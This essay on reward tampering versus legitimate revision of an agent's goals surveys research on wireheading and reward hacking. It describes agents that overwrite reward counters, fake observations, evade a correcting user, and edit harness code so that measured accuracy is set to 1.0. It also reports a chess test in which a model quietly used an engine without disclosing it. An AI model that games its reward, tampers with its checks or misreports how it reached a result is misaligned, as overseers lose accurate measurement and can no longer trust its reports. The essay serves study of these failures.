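# Distinguishing reward tampering from legitimate revision of an agent's own motivational criteria

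## Two ways an agent can change its own standard of success

A motivational criterion is the standard by which an agent ranks outcomes or judges its own success. A person who wants to be fit has one, as does a chess program that ranks winning positions above losing ones. Some agents can change the criterion they act on. People often do this, as when someone decides at forty that salary matters less than it did at twenty-five. A computer program with access to its own code can rewrite the part that scores outcomes.

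An agent can change its standard of success badly, by making success easier to record without getting any more of what the record was meant to track. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) use the term reward tampering when an agent improperly influences the process that produces its reward. Legitimate revision is a change of motivational criterion that is defensible as the agent's own reasoned change, whatever its content. A person can therefore legitimately adopt an aim that everyone else finds dull.

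### Rewards and utilities

A person's criterion for success usually has several parts. A runner may want to stay healthy, aim for a target time over ten kilometres and enjoy the feeling after a run. These usually agree, but they can conflict. Designers of artificial agents mostly have to write the criterion down, which makes its parts easier to see.

The usual setting is reinforcement learning, in which an agent acts, receives a number called the reward, and learns to maximize its total reward. The reward function is the rule that computes this number from information about the state of the world. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) uses the example of an agent that pushes rocks and diamonds around a small grid. The agent's only aim is to maximize its reward, which at each step is the number of diamonds in a goal area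 minus the number of rocks there. For example, two diamonds and one rock give a reward of 1.

Outside a toy world, the reward function is typically a program on a nearby computer that receives data from sensors, and the user may have a way to correct it. Everitt and colleagues call this whole arrangement the reward process. They distinguish the observed reward, which the agent actually receives, from the intended reward, which it would receive if the process worked as meant. If a smudge on the camera makes a rock in the goal area look like a diamond, the intended reward is −1 but the observed reward is +1, so an agent built to maximise observed reward has no motive to clean the lens.

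A utility function differs from a reward, although writers often conflate them. A reward is a signal the agent receives, while a utility function assigns a number to each outcome according to how desirable it is. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a lecture to AI researchers, takes the term from economics and gives the example of a chess-playing robot with an internal register that counts the games it has won. If its utility function amounts to "make this register as big as possible", the robot does better by running a short routine that adds one to the register than by playing chess. If its utility function ranks states of the world by how many games the robot has really won, adding to the register gains it nothing. Omohundro concludes that the second robot doesn't have the problem. It at least has no motive to tamper with the register, but much of the difficulty lies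 in writing such a function for a machine that knows the world only through its sensors and registers.

### From the rat's lever to reward tampering

The word "wireheading", which in its broadest use means driving one's own measure of success directly instead of achieving what it measures, goes back to experiments on rats. *On 'modified human agents'*, a history centred on the neuroscientist John Lilly, traces these to McGill University in the 1950s, where James Olds, a postdoctoral student, and Peter Milner were passing a weak current into rats' brains. One rat kept returning to the spot where it had received the current, as if looking for more. Later rats had a lever that switched the current on, and Yampolskiy reports in *Utility function security in artificially intelligent agents* that they pressed it without rest and would cross an electrified grid to reach it. He also says that the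 rats lost all interest in food and died early, while Everitt and colleagues mention only that they forgot to eat and sleep. The findings of such studies, in rats and later in people, need a closer look than the popular story gives them.

The word "wirehead" came from fiction. Readers commonly credit it to Larry Niven's 1969 novella *The Organleggers*, later retitled *Death by Ecstasy*. In the opening scene, which AbeBooks excerpts, the police find a man dead in an armchair with a small black cylinder on his head and a cord running to the wall socket. The cylinder is "a current addict's transformer", so the scene has the idea but not the word. In a message-board thread, *Origin of "Wirehead"?*, a reader who went through the novella found "current addiction" but not "wirehead", which did appear in a Niven story from 1973. Another reader claims that William Burroughs used the word in *Naked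 Lunch* in 1959, but cites no page. This evidence is thin, but it is enough to make the usual credit to the 1969 novella doubtful.

By 2008, the fear that AI systems would wirehead was common enough for Omohundro to address it in a lecture. He compared a robot that inflates its own reward register to an alcoholic taking a drink and to a rat pressing a lever that sends current through a wire to its brain's reward centre. Hibbard (2013), in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, showed how far the comparison holds. A reinforcement learner that finds a way to feed itself false observations raises its own reward, as the rat does, but an agent with no reward signal has no exact equivalent of the wire.

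Other writers have used "wireheading" much more broadly. Yampolskiy counts counterfeit money, bought product reviews and cheating in exams as human wireheading. He also includes contraception, on the ground that evolution linked pleasure to reproduction and people have separated them. Most couples who use contraception wouldn't consider it cheating. The example shows that whether something counts as tampering depends on whose purpose the measure was supposed to serve.

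In 2016, Everitt and Hutter's *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* still used "the wireheading problem" for an agent's incentive to shortcut its reward sensor. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), a research agenda for training agents on a learned model of what users want, set out more precise terms. It uses "reward hacking" as the general term for getting more reward than intended by exploiting loopholes in the process that determines the reward, and it divides these loopholes into two kinds.

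In reward gaming, the agent scores well by exploiting a flaw in the reward function without changing the function itself. DeepMind gives the example of a student who is rewarded for good homework and copies someone else's answers. An AI system gamed its reward in 2016 in a boat-racing game that gave points for hitting targets along the course. Without altering the scoring, it circled repeatedly through three of the targets and never finished the race.

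In reward tampering, an agent interferes with the process that computes its reward. It might alter the human feedback that trains the reward function, the observations that feed it, the code that implements it, or the memory register that holds the result. A bug in some versions of Super Mario lets a player run arbitrary code by making the right sequence of moves, so a capable enough agent could in principle write itself a higher score. In *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, Everitt, Kumar and Hutter model the problem in a small grid containing rocks and diamonds. The user wants diamonds, but the rule for which objects earn reward is in the grid too, as a word that the agent can push. There are more rocks than diamonds, so the agent gets the most reward by pushing the word until rocks count and then collecting rocks. In their experiments, an ordinary reinforcement learner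 soon found that plan.

The distinction matters in practice because gaming and tampering need different remedies. A designer addresses gaming by writing or training a more accurate reward function, and tampering by protecting the hardware, software and feedback or, as Everitt and colleagues propose, by removing the agent's incentive to interfere. The terminology is not settled, however. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) uses "wireheading" only for manipulation of the measurement and classifies it as a form of reward hacking, while other authors draw the boundaries differently.

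### Why the agent's own verdict doesn't settle the matter

Most work on tampering assumes that the right standard is the one the designer had in mind. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026) describes the typical set-up, in which exploiting the reward channel is the best policy under the current reward and the open question is whether the agent finds the exploit. This set-up leaves out agents that change their criterion for good reason. People do this as an ordinary part of growing up. Some artificial agents need the ability too, including autotelic agents, which generate their own goals and their own tests for whether they have reached them.

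Eurisko, an early program, shows how similar good and bad changes to an agent's own standards can be. Douglas Lenat built it in the late 1970s to make discoveries in many fields, and gave it the power to change its own heuristics and goals. Yampolskiy recounts that Lenat would leave it running overnight and often find it "dead" in the morning. It had changed its rules of judgment so that making no errors counted for as much as making productive discoveries. Doing nothing produces no errors, so Eurisko met its new standard by doing nothing for the rest of the night.

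Eurisko's edit looks like plain tampering, though it isn't silly in itself. A discoverer has good reason to care about avoiding mistakes, and a scientist who came in middle age to value accuracy as highly as novelty would probably earn some respect. But Eurisko could satisfy its new standard by doing nothing. Lenat fixed this by moving the code for the reward function out of the program's reach, which stops the program from corrupting its standard but also from improving it.

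Neither who made the change nor whether the agent is satisfied afterwards is enough to distinguish tampering from legitimate revision. Eurisko and the scientist both changed their own criteria, so self-authorship may be necessary for legitimate revision but is not sufficient. To see why satisfaction isn't enough either, call the old criterion C, the new one C′, and the outcome x. An agent that looks back and reports success is reporting that C′(x) is high, which doesn't show whether C′ was a better criterion to use than C. If the agent was free to choose C′, the easiest way to get a high score was to choose an undemanding criterion, so the agents one should worry about are the most easily satisfied. Dissatisfaction doesn't show that a revision was legitimate, though, since a standard can be both harsh and pointless.

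Yampolskiy argues that if nothing outside an agent validates its values, changing those values to fit the world is as valid as changing the world to fit them. He notes that people strongly prefer to change the world, but an agent could edit that preference too, and it would then see nothing wrong with having done so. The agent's own report that all is well therefore cannot distinguish tampering from legitimate revision.

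### A walker and a pedometer

A hypothetical walker wants to be fit, so she buys a pedometer and sets herself a target of 8,000 steps a day. Her goal is fitness, and the step count is her measurement channel, the part of the world, usually small, that an agent uses to measure its success. After a month, she does one of four things.

- (a) She sits on the sofa and shakes the pedometer until it shows 8,000.
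- (b) She cuts the daily target to zero.
- (c) She learns that steps track fitness poorly, and switches to her resting heart rate.
- (d) She gives up fitness for chess.

In all four versions the doing is hers, and in all four she may go to bed pleased with herself.

Shaking the pedometer looks like a clear case of tampering. She has corrupted the reading she checks against her criterion, but not the criterion itself, since the target is still 8,000 steps. The pedometer shows 8,000 when it should show perhaps 900, and her heart and lungs are no fitter than before.

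The switch to heart rate looks just as clearly legitimate. She keeps the same aim, and she dropped the old measure because of something she learned about it. The new measure can also show that she is doing badly, which is reassuring. But this judgment depends on how she came to switch. If she had first looked up her heart rate, seen that it was flattering, and only then found the case against counting steps, the same switch would look more suspect.

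Cutting the step target to zero is hard to classify. It resembles the Eurisko case in that she will meet the new standard every day, even when she is in bed with flu. But zero is the right target for somebody with a stress fracture, and it may be right for somebody who notices that counting has become a compulsion and wants to go for a walk without it. The edit is identical in each case. It also matters whether she still wants to be fit. If she does, and knows that she is no longer doing much about it, she has fooled nobody, but if being fit now means only "zero steps, target met" to her, she has fooled herself.

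Chess raises a different difficulty. It is a real test, since opponents will beat her and she can't fake her rating. But the change fails by her prior ends, meaning what she was aiming at before it, including the purpose her old criterion served, because chess does nothing for her fitness. If a legitimate change always had to serve the earlier end, nobody could legitimately give one up, but if it never had to, anyone who was failing could escape by wanting something else. From the fact that she now plays chess, we can't tell whether she realized she had only wanted to be fit to impress her brother or simply found the hills steep.

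Six questions, best asked in this order, help with cases like hers. What did the agent change? Is the new criterion still about the world, or only about the reward channel? What reasons did the agent have for the change? Does the change serve its earlier aims? Did the agent learn something about what to value, or did it steer what it would learn? Was the change its own?

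## Stating what was changed and by whose standard it counts as tampering

A walker can meet her daily step target by shaking her pedometer or by cutting the target to zero. Shaking the pedometer changes the reading, while cutting the target changes what counts as enough. Judging a change therefore starts with identifying which part of the system the agent altered. With artificial agents, an inspector can often establish this from code or logs. It is harder to establish whether the alteration was improper, because that depends on what someone wanted the system to do.

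### The reward function, its inputs and its feedback

Everitt and colleagues divide reward tampering according to whether the agent improperly influences the reward function or the information that reaches it. An agent can influence the function directly, by editing its code or overwriting its output. It can also manipulate the feedback that trains or corrects the function, which they call feedback tampering. They imagine an agent that receives wireless updates from its manufacturer and designs its own update to keep its reward always at the maximum. Because the agent used the ordinary route for corrections, the change could easily be mistaken for routine maintenance.

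Tampering with the inputs changes neither the reward function nor the feedback. In another of their examples, a self-driving car finds a bug in its GPS receiver that makes it appear to have arrived, and it stops driving. The rule that rewards the car for reaching its destination is unchanged and still sensible, but the car is on the wrong street.

Real cases can be harder to classify. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* mentions a robotic gripper that learned to position itself between a camera and an object so that it appeared to have grasped the object. The gripper did nothing to the camera, and its job required it to move about in front of it. A reward function relies on a relationship between what it observes and the features of the world that matter for the task, and this relationship varies in normal use, such as when a robot turns its head. Everitt and colleagues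 say that an agent tampers with the inputs if it pushes the relationship beyond the range of variation that the designer intended. By that definition the gripper probably did tamper, since the designer presumably relied on the camera to show whether it was holding anything.

The word "wireheading" doesn't reliably identify which part the agent changed. In 2016, Everitt and Hutter used it only for agents that subvert their evidence or their reward, and treated self-modification as a related problem in a companion paper. In their model, a judge sees the true state of the world *s* and issues an inner reward *u\**(*s*), where *u\** is the true utility function. The agent receives only *d*(*u\**(*s*)), where *d* represents any change the agent has made to the signal. If the agent has changed nothing, *d* returns its input unchanged. If a chess-playing agent has rigged its sensor, *d* returns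 1 whether the agent won or lost.

The companion paper, *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016), models an agent whose every action also selects the utility function it will use next. Its example is another chess player, which submits moves through a text interface. The player's initial utility function is the reward it receives, which depends on legal moves and wins. A bug in the interface lets it submit a command that replaces this function with the constant 1. The reports of the game are still accurate, but they no longer affect how the agent scores itself.

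The two chess players show that judging a change by the criterion it replaced isn't enough. To catch both players' changes, one has to know what the reward was for. Suppose the old criterion was "get as much reward as possible". The player that rewrote its utility function does badly by this criterion, because it no longer has a reason to win and its rewards will fall. The player that corrupted its sensor does perfectly, because the criterion was about received reward. Anyone who applies the old criterion literally will therefore object to the rewrite and miss the corrupted sensor.

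### Accidental drift and deliberate hacking

In *Goal Changes in Intelligent Agents*, Herd, Read and colleagues classify changes by whether they affect an agent's motives or its representations of the world, and by whether they happen by accident or on purpose. They call it motivation drift when a person learns to like mushrooms, and representation drift when a person comes to think of cows as pets and so wants to protect them. The second person's criterion, "protect pets", is still worded the same, so comparing the old text with the new would not reveal the change.

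The deliberate changes are motivation hacking and representation hacking. Herd and colleagues illustrate motivation hacking with an imagined implant that keeps its owner in ecstasy, pausing only long enough for the owner to meet their physical needs. Their example of representation hacking is an agent that values cute, fluffy bunnies and decides to simulate them because real ones need somewhere to live. They count both as wireheading, which they define as deliberate editing that makes an agent's effective goals easier to attain.

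The walker's switch from steps to heart rate fits none of these four categories. It wasn't drift, because she made it deliberately, and it wasn't hacking, because she wasn't looking for an easier goal. The omission is understandable, since the taxonomy describes ways for AI systems to go wrong, but it means we can't use the taxonomy alone to identify legitimate revision. Herd and colleagues, for example, class Buddhism as representation hacking because it advocates deliberately reinterpreting the meaning and value of events, and they think it probably crosses into motivation hacking too. Many Buddhists would reply that the new interpretation is the accurate one. If they are right, they have learned something, and to call the change hacking is to assume that they haven't.

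The paper also gives a reason not to forbid revision altogether. Hardwired goals prevent motivation drift, but an agent that keeps learning may come to interpret its fixed goals differently. An agent with the goal of making people happy might begin benevolently and later conclude that forcing heroin on them works better. People seem to have some protection against this, because their subgoals acquire a value of their own. For example, a Christian who loses their faith often goes on believing in helping the poor. But an agent whose subgoals can acquire value like this is also more open to hacking, so a designer who reduces one of these risks increases the other.

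Herd and colleagues' distinction between drift and hacking depends on the agent's purpose, which is hard to establish in software. Wang, Zhang and Shao (2026), in *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents*, avoid this problem by classifying only what an inspector can observe before and after a change. They study agents that improve by editing their own harness, the code around a language model that coordinates its tools, memory and repeated calls. For each suspect edit, they record which operation it affects (running a new version, evaluating it, selecting it, recording the result or passing material to later rounds) and which of seven obligations it breaks. In one example, two lines in an otherwise harmless change overwrite the measured accuracy with 1.0 just before the program saves it. The scoring code still works, so an inspector who checked only that code would miss the change.

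Wang and colleagues tested whether language models could detect such edits by planting tampering edits in real harness changes. They paired each one with a benign edit at the same location. GPT-5.6 Luna correctly judged whether an edit was tampering about 90% of the time, but it identified the broken obligation only about half the time. In real runs of five systems, it reported tampering in 18% to 85% of iterations, depending on the system. The edits in these runs had no verified labels, so the rates are only as reliable as the model's judgments. The method doesn't require an account of the agent's intent, but it still needs a list of obligations, and someone has to decide what a measurement should measure and which files an agent may touch.

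### Armstrong's barometers

In *Defining AI wireheading* (2019), AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong describes an AI that controls the weather and earns reward for raising air pressure. He considers it clearly wireheading if the AI rewrites its internal reward counter or the input to that counter, or threatens the humans who decide what the input should be. He takes the same view if it takes control of all the world's barometers and sets them to record high pressure, or builds a small dome around each barometer and pumps in extra air.

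The AI could instead fill the atmosphere with carbon dioxide. This would be a disaster that nobody who asked for higher pressure wanted, but Armstrong doesn't consider it a central example of wireheading, because atmospheric pressure really would have risen.

Armstrong's definition starts from a goal *G*, which may be only implicit. An agent wireheads if, instead of moving towards *G*, it manipulates a "narrow measurement channel", which should measure *G* but stops doing so once the agent interferes. "Narrow" means much smaller than the thing measured. The counter, the barometers and the pockets of air under the small domes are tiny compared with the atmosphere, whereas the carbon dioxide changes the world on the same scale as the goal. The channel doesn't have to be specified in advance, so the definition can cover the threatened humans as well as the wire.

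Some cases remain unclear. If the AI built one dome around the whole planet and pumped in air, it would not be wireheading. But the small domes could grow and merge until they became that dome, and there is no particular size at which they would stop counting as wireheading. One reader objected that an AI wouldn't build medium-sized domes, since no reasonably simple utility function would make them the best plan. That may be true of a perfect optimizer, but a less than perfect one might well build them, and a person would still have to judge whether that was wireheading.

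How narrow a channel is also depends on how rich the goal is. Armstrong thinks the boat that circled through the same three targets probably wasn't wireheading, because its world contained little besides driving around and hitting targets. The label would fit better if an agent found a similar trick in a corner of SimCity, where the score should reflect building and running a whole city. Armstrong also excludes ordinary teaching to the test, since a teacher would drill pupils and have them memorize facts anyway.

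An earlier definition avoided questions of size. Under it, an agent was wireheading if it exploited a gap between its true utility, calculated from reality, and a substitute utility, calculated from its model of reality. Armstrong considers this too general. It would include the carbon dioxide case if the AI's model left out which gases the air contains, because any high-pressure atmosphere would then count as a success in the model. It covers almost every case where an agent pursues a proxy at the expense of the real objective. That breadth may suit somebody who only wants to know whether an agent is failing to pursue its real objective. But both definitions need a fixed objective for comparison, either *G* or the true utility, and when an agent has revised its criterion, the parties may disagree about what that objective should be.

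Rohin Shah, who wrote a newsletter on alignment research, doubted that wireheading was a category worth having. Shah saw it as a fuzzy subset of specification gaming, which DeepMind defines as behaviour that meets the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. Shah would be surprised by a method that solved all of wireheading but not specification gaming. Narrower kinds with clear distinguishing features, such as reward tampering, might have their own solutions, but Shah didn't usually expect them to be the major sources of risk from AI.

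This is a good objection for an engineer looking for remedies, but it matters less to someone judging a single change. That person can use a category with unclear boundaries as long as most cases fall well inside or outside it. They can also use Armstrong's definition to check how little of the world the agent had to alter to record a success.

### The conditions the user had in mind

Everitt and colleagues also conclude, by a more formal argument, that what counts as tampering depends on human purposes. A Markov decision process, the standard model in reinforcement learning, consists of the states the world can be in, the actions an agent can take, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and the reward in each state. They point out that such a model alone is not enough to determine whether an agent has tampered with its reward function.

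The reward can be written as *R*(*S*, Θ), where *S* is the state of the world and Θ is the current setting of the reward function. When the model separates Θ from *S*, an agent that changes Θ to get more reward looks like a tamperer. But a modeller could just as well treat the pair (*S*, Θ) as one larger state. The agent has then moved from a state with low reward to one with high reward, as it does when it performs the task well. The transitions and rewards are the same in both descriptions, and nothing in them distinguishes Θ from the rest of the state.

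Everitt and colleagues therefore add to the model an intended setting Θ\*, which gives the intended reward *R*(*S*, Θ\*). They also add a set of conditions under which the user expects the actual reward function to match the intended one, at least eventually. These typically include the agent leaving the source code and feedback alone. An agent tampers with its reward function if it influences the function by making one of these conditions fail. In a version of the rocks-and-diamonds grid, the agent can do this just by walking around the user who would have corrected it. A user who had invited the agent to propose a better reward function would have set different conditions, and the same change to the reward function might break none of them.

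Users rarely write such conditions down. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) notes that task descriptions state the task without listing everything an agent may and may not do. Its own test prompts tell agents to follow the rules of a game but don't specify what agents may do with the surrounding files. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) separates flawed rewards from environments with too few constraints but calls the boundary "necessarily fuzzy", because rewards and constraints together specify the task.

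An agent can't always recover the user's intention from the reward. In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, Cohen, Hutter and Osborne analyse an idealized agent that learns about its goal from what it observes. If its users send a large reward to indicate that something in the world pleases them, the agent may conclude that sending the reward is what pleased them, and no observation could refute this.

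In a small experiment from November 2026, Hoang (2026), in *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, repeated a test in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra plays a strong chess program and scores only if it wins. Astra is first told that the test will evaluate "your ability to play chess". It used the chess engine Stockfish in all 20 runs, winning 19 games and drawing one, and never disclosed the engine in its final output. This is at most reward gaming as this report defines it, because Astra did not alter the scoring. As with tampering, whether the label applies depends on what the user intended by that phrase.

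Hoang then linked the words "your own ability" to a short file, which defined them as the capacity to perform a task through one's own knowledge, understanding and reasoning. The file didn't mention engines or forbid any tool. In five runs with this prompt, Astra read the definition first, never used the engine and lost every game. Hoang also tested 41 prompt configurations to find a shorter fix, and ran the best five ten times each. Replacing "your ability" with "your own reasoning" reduced engine use to one game in ten. A linked file containing only "Your own knowledge." reduced it to three in ten.

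Hoang concludes that the original result is weaker evidence that Astra knowingly broke a rule it understood. This seems right, although the runs were few and covered a single task. Astra's silence about the engine fits either reading, since a player who thought engines were allowed might not think to mention one. In a reply, Brendan Long pointed out that Hoang could try phrasings until one worked, whereas a user with a practical task needs to know beforehand that the AI will do what they intend. Hoang is asking whether Astra was at fault, while Long is asking whether a user can rely on it. Everitt and colleagues' definition of tampering is closer to Long's concern, because an agent can make an intended condition fail without knowing that the condition exists.

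### When the agent sets the criterion itself

So far the standard has come from a designer or user. Armstrong accepts that wireheading is therefore "in the eye of the beholder". If we had entered an AI in a contest for the highest score and didn't care how it got there, it could take over the scoring system without wireheading. But the walker has no designer whose intentions could settle whether she may cut her step target. An autotelic agent has a designer, but the designer may have had no view about a particular goal the agent set itself.

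Taken literally, the criterion the agent held before the change is too strict a substitute, because it would rule out nearly every real change of mind. Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) cites the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber's rule that a self-rewriting program may change its utility function only after proving that the change is useful by its present one. Hibbard proves that an agent which changes itself only for a strict gain by its present utility function will never choose to change that function, which is reassuring if the present function is good. As a test of legitimacy, however, the old criterion would also count against the walker's switch to heart rate if the new regime meant fewer steps. It can also miss corrupted evidence entirely, as in the case of the chess player with the fixed sensor.

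A better standard is the purpose the old criterion served. The walker counted steps to be fit, so shaking the pedometer is tampering, while switching to heart rate is a legitimate revision. The standard also works for both chess players, as long as the reward was meant to encourage good chess.

The purpose used to judge a change should be one that the agent itself held. Herd and colleagues describe wireheading as subverting a reward system's "original functionality", but for human pleasure that would make evolutionary function the standard, and people who use contraception have no reason to accept that standard. An agent may also hold one purpose for the sake of another. The walker wanted steps for the sake of fitness, and perhaps fitness for the sake of a good life, and almost any change could pass as serving a good life. It seems fairest to use the purpose that the agent would have given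 before it had any motive to redescribe it. Evidence of this includes the agent's earlier statements and what it did when the measure did not track the purpose. If the walker used to go for a swim knowing that the pedometer would miss it, she cared about more than steps. An artificial agent that picked a goal at random may have no further purpose, and then this standard cannot determine whether a change was tampering.

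Some people conclude from such difficulties that there is no fact about whether an agent is wireheading. They argue that every such verdict assumes some goal, and that each value rests only on other values. On this view, a heroin user may simply be getting what they want, and only an observer with different values would see a malfunction.

The premise is mostly right, but the conclusion doesn't follow. Once someone has named a goal, whether an agent reached it or only corrupted the measure of it is a factual question. The walker who shook her pedometer is no fitter, whatever anyone thinks of fitness. The goal can also be the agent's own. Many people read the news compulsively while wishing, before, during and afterwards, that they weren't doing it. The argument does show that calling something "tampering" is incomplete until someone says by which standard. The claim that the walker tampered,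 given that she wanted to be fit, is complete, and other people can check it.

One of the obligations Wang and colleagues list, that a record should match what it is said to represent, is useful here because it depends less on anyone's goals. If the walker cuts her target to zero and then tells her doctor that she is keeping fit because she meets it every day, her report is misleading no matter who set the target. She would not mislead anyone by saying that she had given up on fitness.

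For the same reason, her move to chess doesn't automatically count as tampering. Chess doesn't serve the purpose her step count served, but she has left the pedometer alone and doesn't offer her chess rating as evidence that she is fit. A change that fails to serve an earlier purpose warrants closer examination, but that failure alone doesn't make it tampering.

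## Checking whether the new criterion is still about the world

Once an inspector knows what the agent altered, the next step is to check whether success under the new criterion still depends on anything beyond the agent's own readings. For example, a parent who wants their children to be safe succeeds only if the children are safe, but a parent who wants to feel sure that they are safe might succeed by taking a sedative. The two parents usually behave alike because the ordinary way to feel sure is to check on the children, but they behave differently once there is an easier way to get the feeling.

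Hibbard gives an example in *Model-based Utility Functions*. His dogs are out of sight, but he believes they are resting in the kitchen and judges that they are reasonably happy. He bases this judgment on a mental model of the kitchen, which he built from past observations. Because he cares about the dogs, he has a motive to avoid delusions about them. He can still watch a film, because he knows it is make-believe and doesn't let its false input change his view of how the dogs are doing. Taking in false signals is therefore harmless as long as the agent doesn't count them towards success.

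### The delusion box

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau ask which kinds of agent would deceive themselves if they could do so freely. Their delusion box is any mechanism that lets an agent alter its observations before it receives them. They divide the world into an inner environment, where things really happen, and the box, which lies between that environment and the agent. At each step the agent acts on the inner environment and chooses a short program *d* for the box. If the inner environment produces observation *e*, the agent receives *d*(*e*). At first *d* leaves every observation unchanged. They then consider four agents that differ in what they maximize.

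The reward-seeking agent maximizes a number between 0 and 1 that forms part of each observation, and it can program the box to show 1 at every step. Let *p* be the probability the agent gives to the box's existence, and *r* the average reward it expects from honest work. The agent expects at least *p* per step from using the box and at most *pr* + (1 − *p*) from not using it, because the reward can't exceed 1 even in a world without a box. It will use the box once *p* is greater than 1/(2 − *r*). If *r* is 0.5, it needs to be just over two-thirds sure that the box exists. A higher *r* raises this threshold but only delays the agent's use of the box, because the agent can become surer by exploring.

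The goal-seeking agent has no reward signal to inflate, but it can still fake reaching its goal. Ring and Orseau define the goal as a pattern of observations, so the agent can have the box display the shortest pattern that qualifies. The agent scores 1 when it reaches the goal, and each step of delay halves that value. If the real route takes ten steps and the fake one takes three, the fake route is worth 128 times as much, and the agent will prefer it as long as it assigns a probability above 1 in 128 to the box existing.

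The prediction-seeking agent scores 1 whenever it correctly predicts its next observation. It makes errors in a complicated world, so it sets the box to show something monotonous and is right every time. The knowledge-seeking agent instead tries to rule out as many hypotheses about its environment as it can, so it learns most from observations it didn't expect. The box shows only what the agent told it to show, so the agent learns nothing from it except that the box exists. Ring and Orseau argue that the best agent of this kind will not use the box consistently, though it might try it out.

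These results are arguments, not full proofs, but the reasoning is easy to follow. The goal-seeking case is a useful warning that an aim worded as "reach the goal" can still be about readings rather than the world. The knowledge-seeking agent's utility also depends only on what it observes, but that agent still has to interact with the world because it can't surprise itself. An inspector should therefore check whether the agent could satisfy a criterion regardless of what happens in the world, rather than rely on the criterion's wording.

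An agent's general alertness is poor evidence that its criterion is still about the world. Ring and Orseau's goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have to replace their observations, which blinds them, but their reward-seeking agent can overwrite only the reward and still observe everything else. Ring and Orseau then suppose that the environment can rewrite the agent's code. They argue that, under reasonable conditions, the reward-seeking agent then behaves exactly like an agent whose only aim is to survive, because it can keep its reward at 1 only while its code stays intact. It would watch its surroundings closely, but only for threats.

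Everitt and colleagues built a small version of the problem into their world of rocks and diamonds. The agent sees four squares at a time, and by visiting a special square it can add a fake diamond to its view, like a picture taped to a camera lens. It gets the most observed reward by covering all four squares with fake diamonds and then walking to the goal area. If the agent shares a camera with the reward function, it has some reason to keep the lens clear, since it needs to see where it is going, but it has no such reason if the cameras are separate.

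### Scoring a model of the world

Hibbard's reply to Ring and Orseau was to compute utility from the agent's model of its environment. The agent infers this model from its past actions and observations, then scores outcomes by the model's state. In one of his two examples, the environment contains what amounts to an on/off switch, which it resets at random every fourth step and otherwise leaves unchanged. The agent scores 1 when it correctly guesses the switch's next position.

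An agent that watches the switch can predict it on three steps out of four and has to guess at random on the other, so it scores 0.875 on average. If it uses the delusion box to replace its view, it has to guess at random on every step and scores 0.5. The agent leaves the box alone because making the display show whatever it likes wouldn't improve its guesses.

This result doesn't contradict Ring and Orseau, whose self-deluding agents score observations alone. Hibbard's agent also takes its own actions into account, so its model can represent that the agent put a certain picture there itself. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), a later statement of the proposal, makes utility a function of the agent's entire history for the same reason. According to Everitt and colleagues, the method should also work for the fake diamonds. The agent saw the real diamonds before it covered the lens and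 can clear the lens again, so keeping track of where they are would help a model that it trains to predict future observations.

Hibbard acknowledges the approach's limits. He gives two examples and no general proof. The designer also has to specify what matters before knowing how the agent will come to represent it. A utility function that gives 1 "when John Smith is healthy" works only if the agent's model contains something that matches John Smith and his health. The agent's motive to keep observing also comes from uncertainty. In a perfectly predictable environment, an agent that has learned the rules gains nothing from further observation, so it has no particular reason to avoid the delusion box.

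The problem is harder when the model changes. Everitt and colleagues imagine a model that represents 90% confidence in state 1 over state 2 as the pair (0.9, 0.1). After retraining or tampering, it might represent the same belief as (0.1, 0.9). If the reward function still interprets the pair the old way, it will encourage the opposite behaviour, although nothing in the world has changed. An agent that foresees this may try to stop anyone from updating its model, presumably including some updates that would improve it.

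Designers can remove that motive by having the agent plan as if it will always use its present model. Even then, the agent may find belief states that the reward function wrongly scores as success. If the agent's observations never show whether it has done the task, its beliefs won't either.

In a later note, Hibbard accepts that the agent needs an accurate model, but argues that an agent with an inaccurate one has simpler problems than wireheading, like a person who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer. That is a fair reply for errors this large, but it is less convincing for flattering ones. A person can be right about everyday matters and wrong for decades only about how well their own work is going. When an agent scores itself by its beliefs, an inspector should also check how it formed those beliefs.

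### The experience machine

Robert Nozick described a version of the delusion box for people in *The Experience Machine*, a passage from his 1974 book *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*. You float in a tank while neuropsychologists stimulate your brain to give you whatever experiences you choose, such as writing a great novel. While you are inside, you believe the experiences are really happening. Other people can plug in too, so nobody needs you to stay outside. Nozick expected most people to refuse. He thought we want to do certain things as well as experience doing them, to be a certain kind of person, and to be in contact with a reality that people didn't make.

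He adds that we sometimes want an experience only because we first want to do the thing itself. The novelist in the tank is delighted because she thinks she has written a novel. If she learned that she hadn't, much of her delight would probably disappear, even if the machine could still produce every other sensation of authorship. She valued her satisfaction largely because she took it as a sign that she had written something.

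Philosophers have mostly used the experience machine against hedonism, the view that only pleasure and pain make a life go well or badly for the person living it. Bramble (2016), in *The Experience Machine*, sets out the argument in two premises: plugging in would not be best for you, and hedonism implies that it would be. It follows that hedonism is false. Bramble also mentions a dissenting reading by Fred Feldman, who finds in the 1974 text only a psychological claim about what matters to us. That more modest claim is enough for judging a change of criterion, because if it is true, the goal of writing a good novel differs from the goal of feeling as if one had written it.

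Refusing Nozick's experience machine might not show that people value reality, since they could refuse it for other reasons. Weijers (2013), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, put Nozick's case to 79 first-year students, and 66 of them preferred reality. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*, about a third of those 66 had rejected part of the story, for example by worrying that the machine would break down. Another 9% of them said it would be depressing to come out every two years, as Nozick's original version requires. Philosophers did no better in a 2018 study by Guido Löhr, in which 46% of those who chose reality made mistakes of this kind, compared with 39% of other people.

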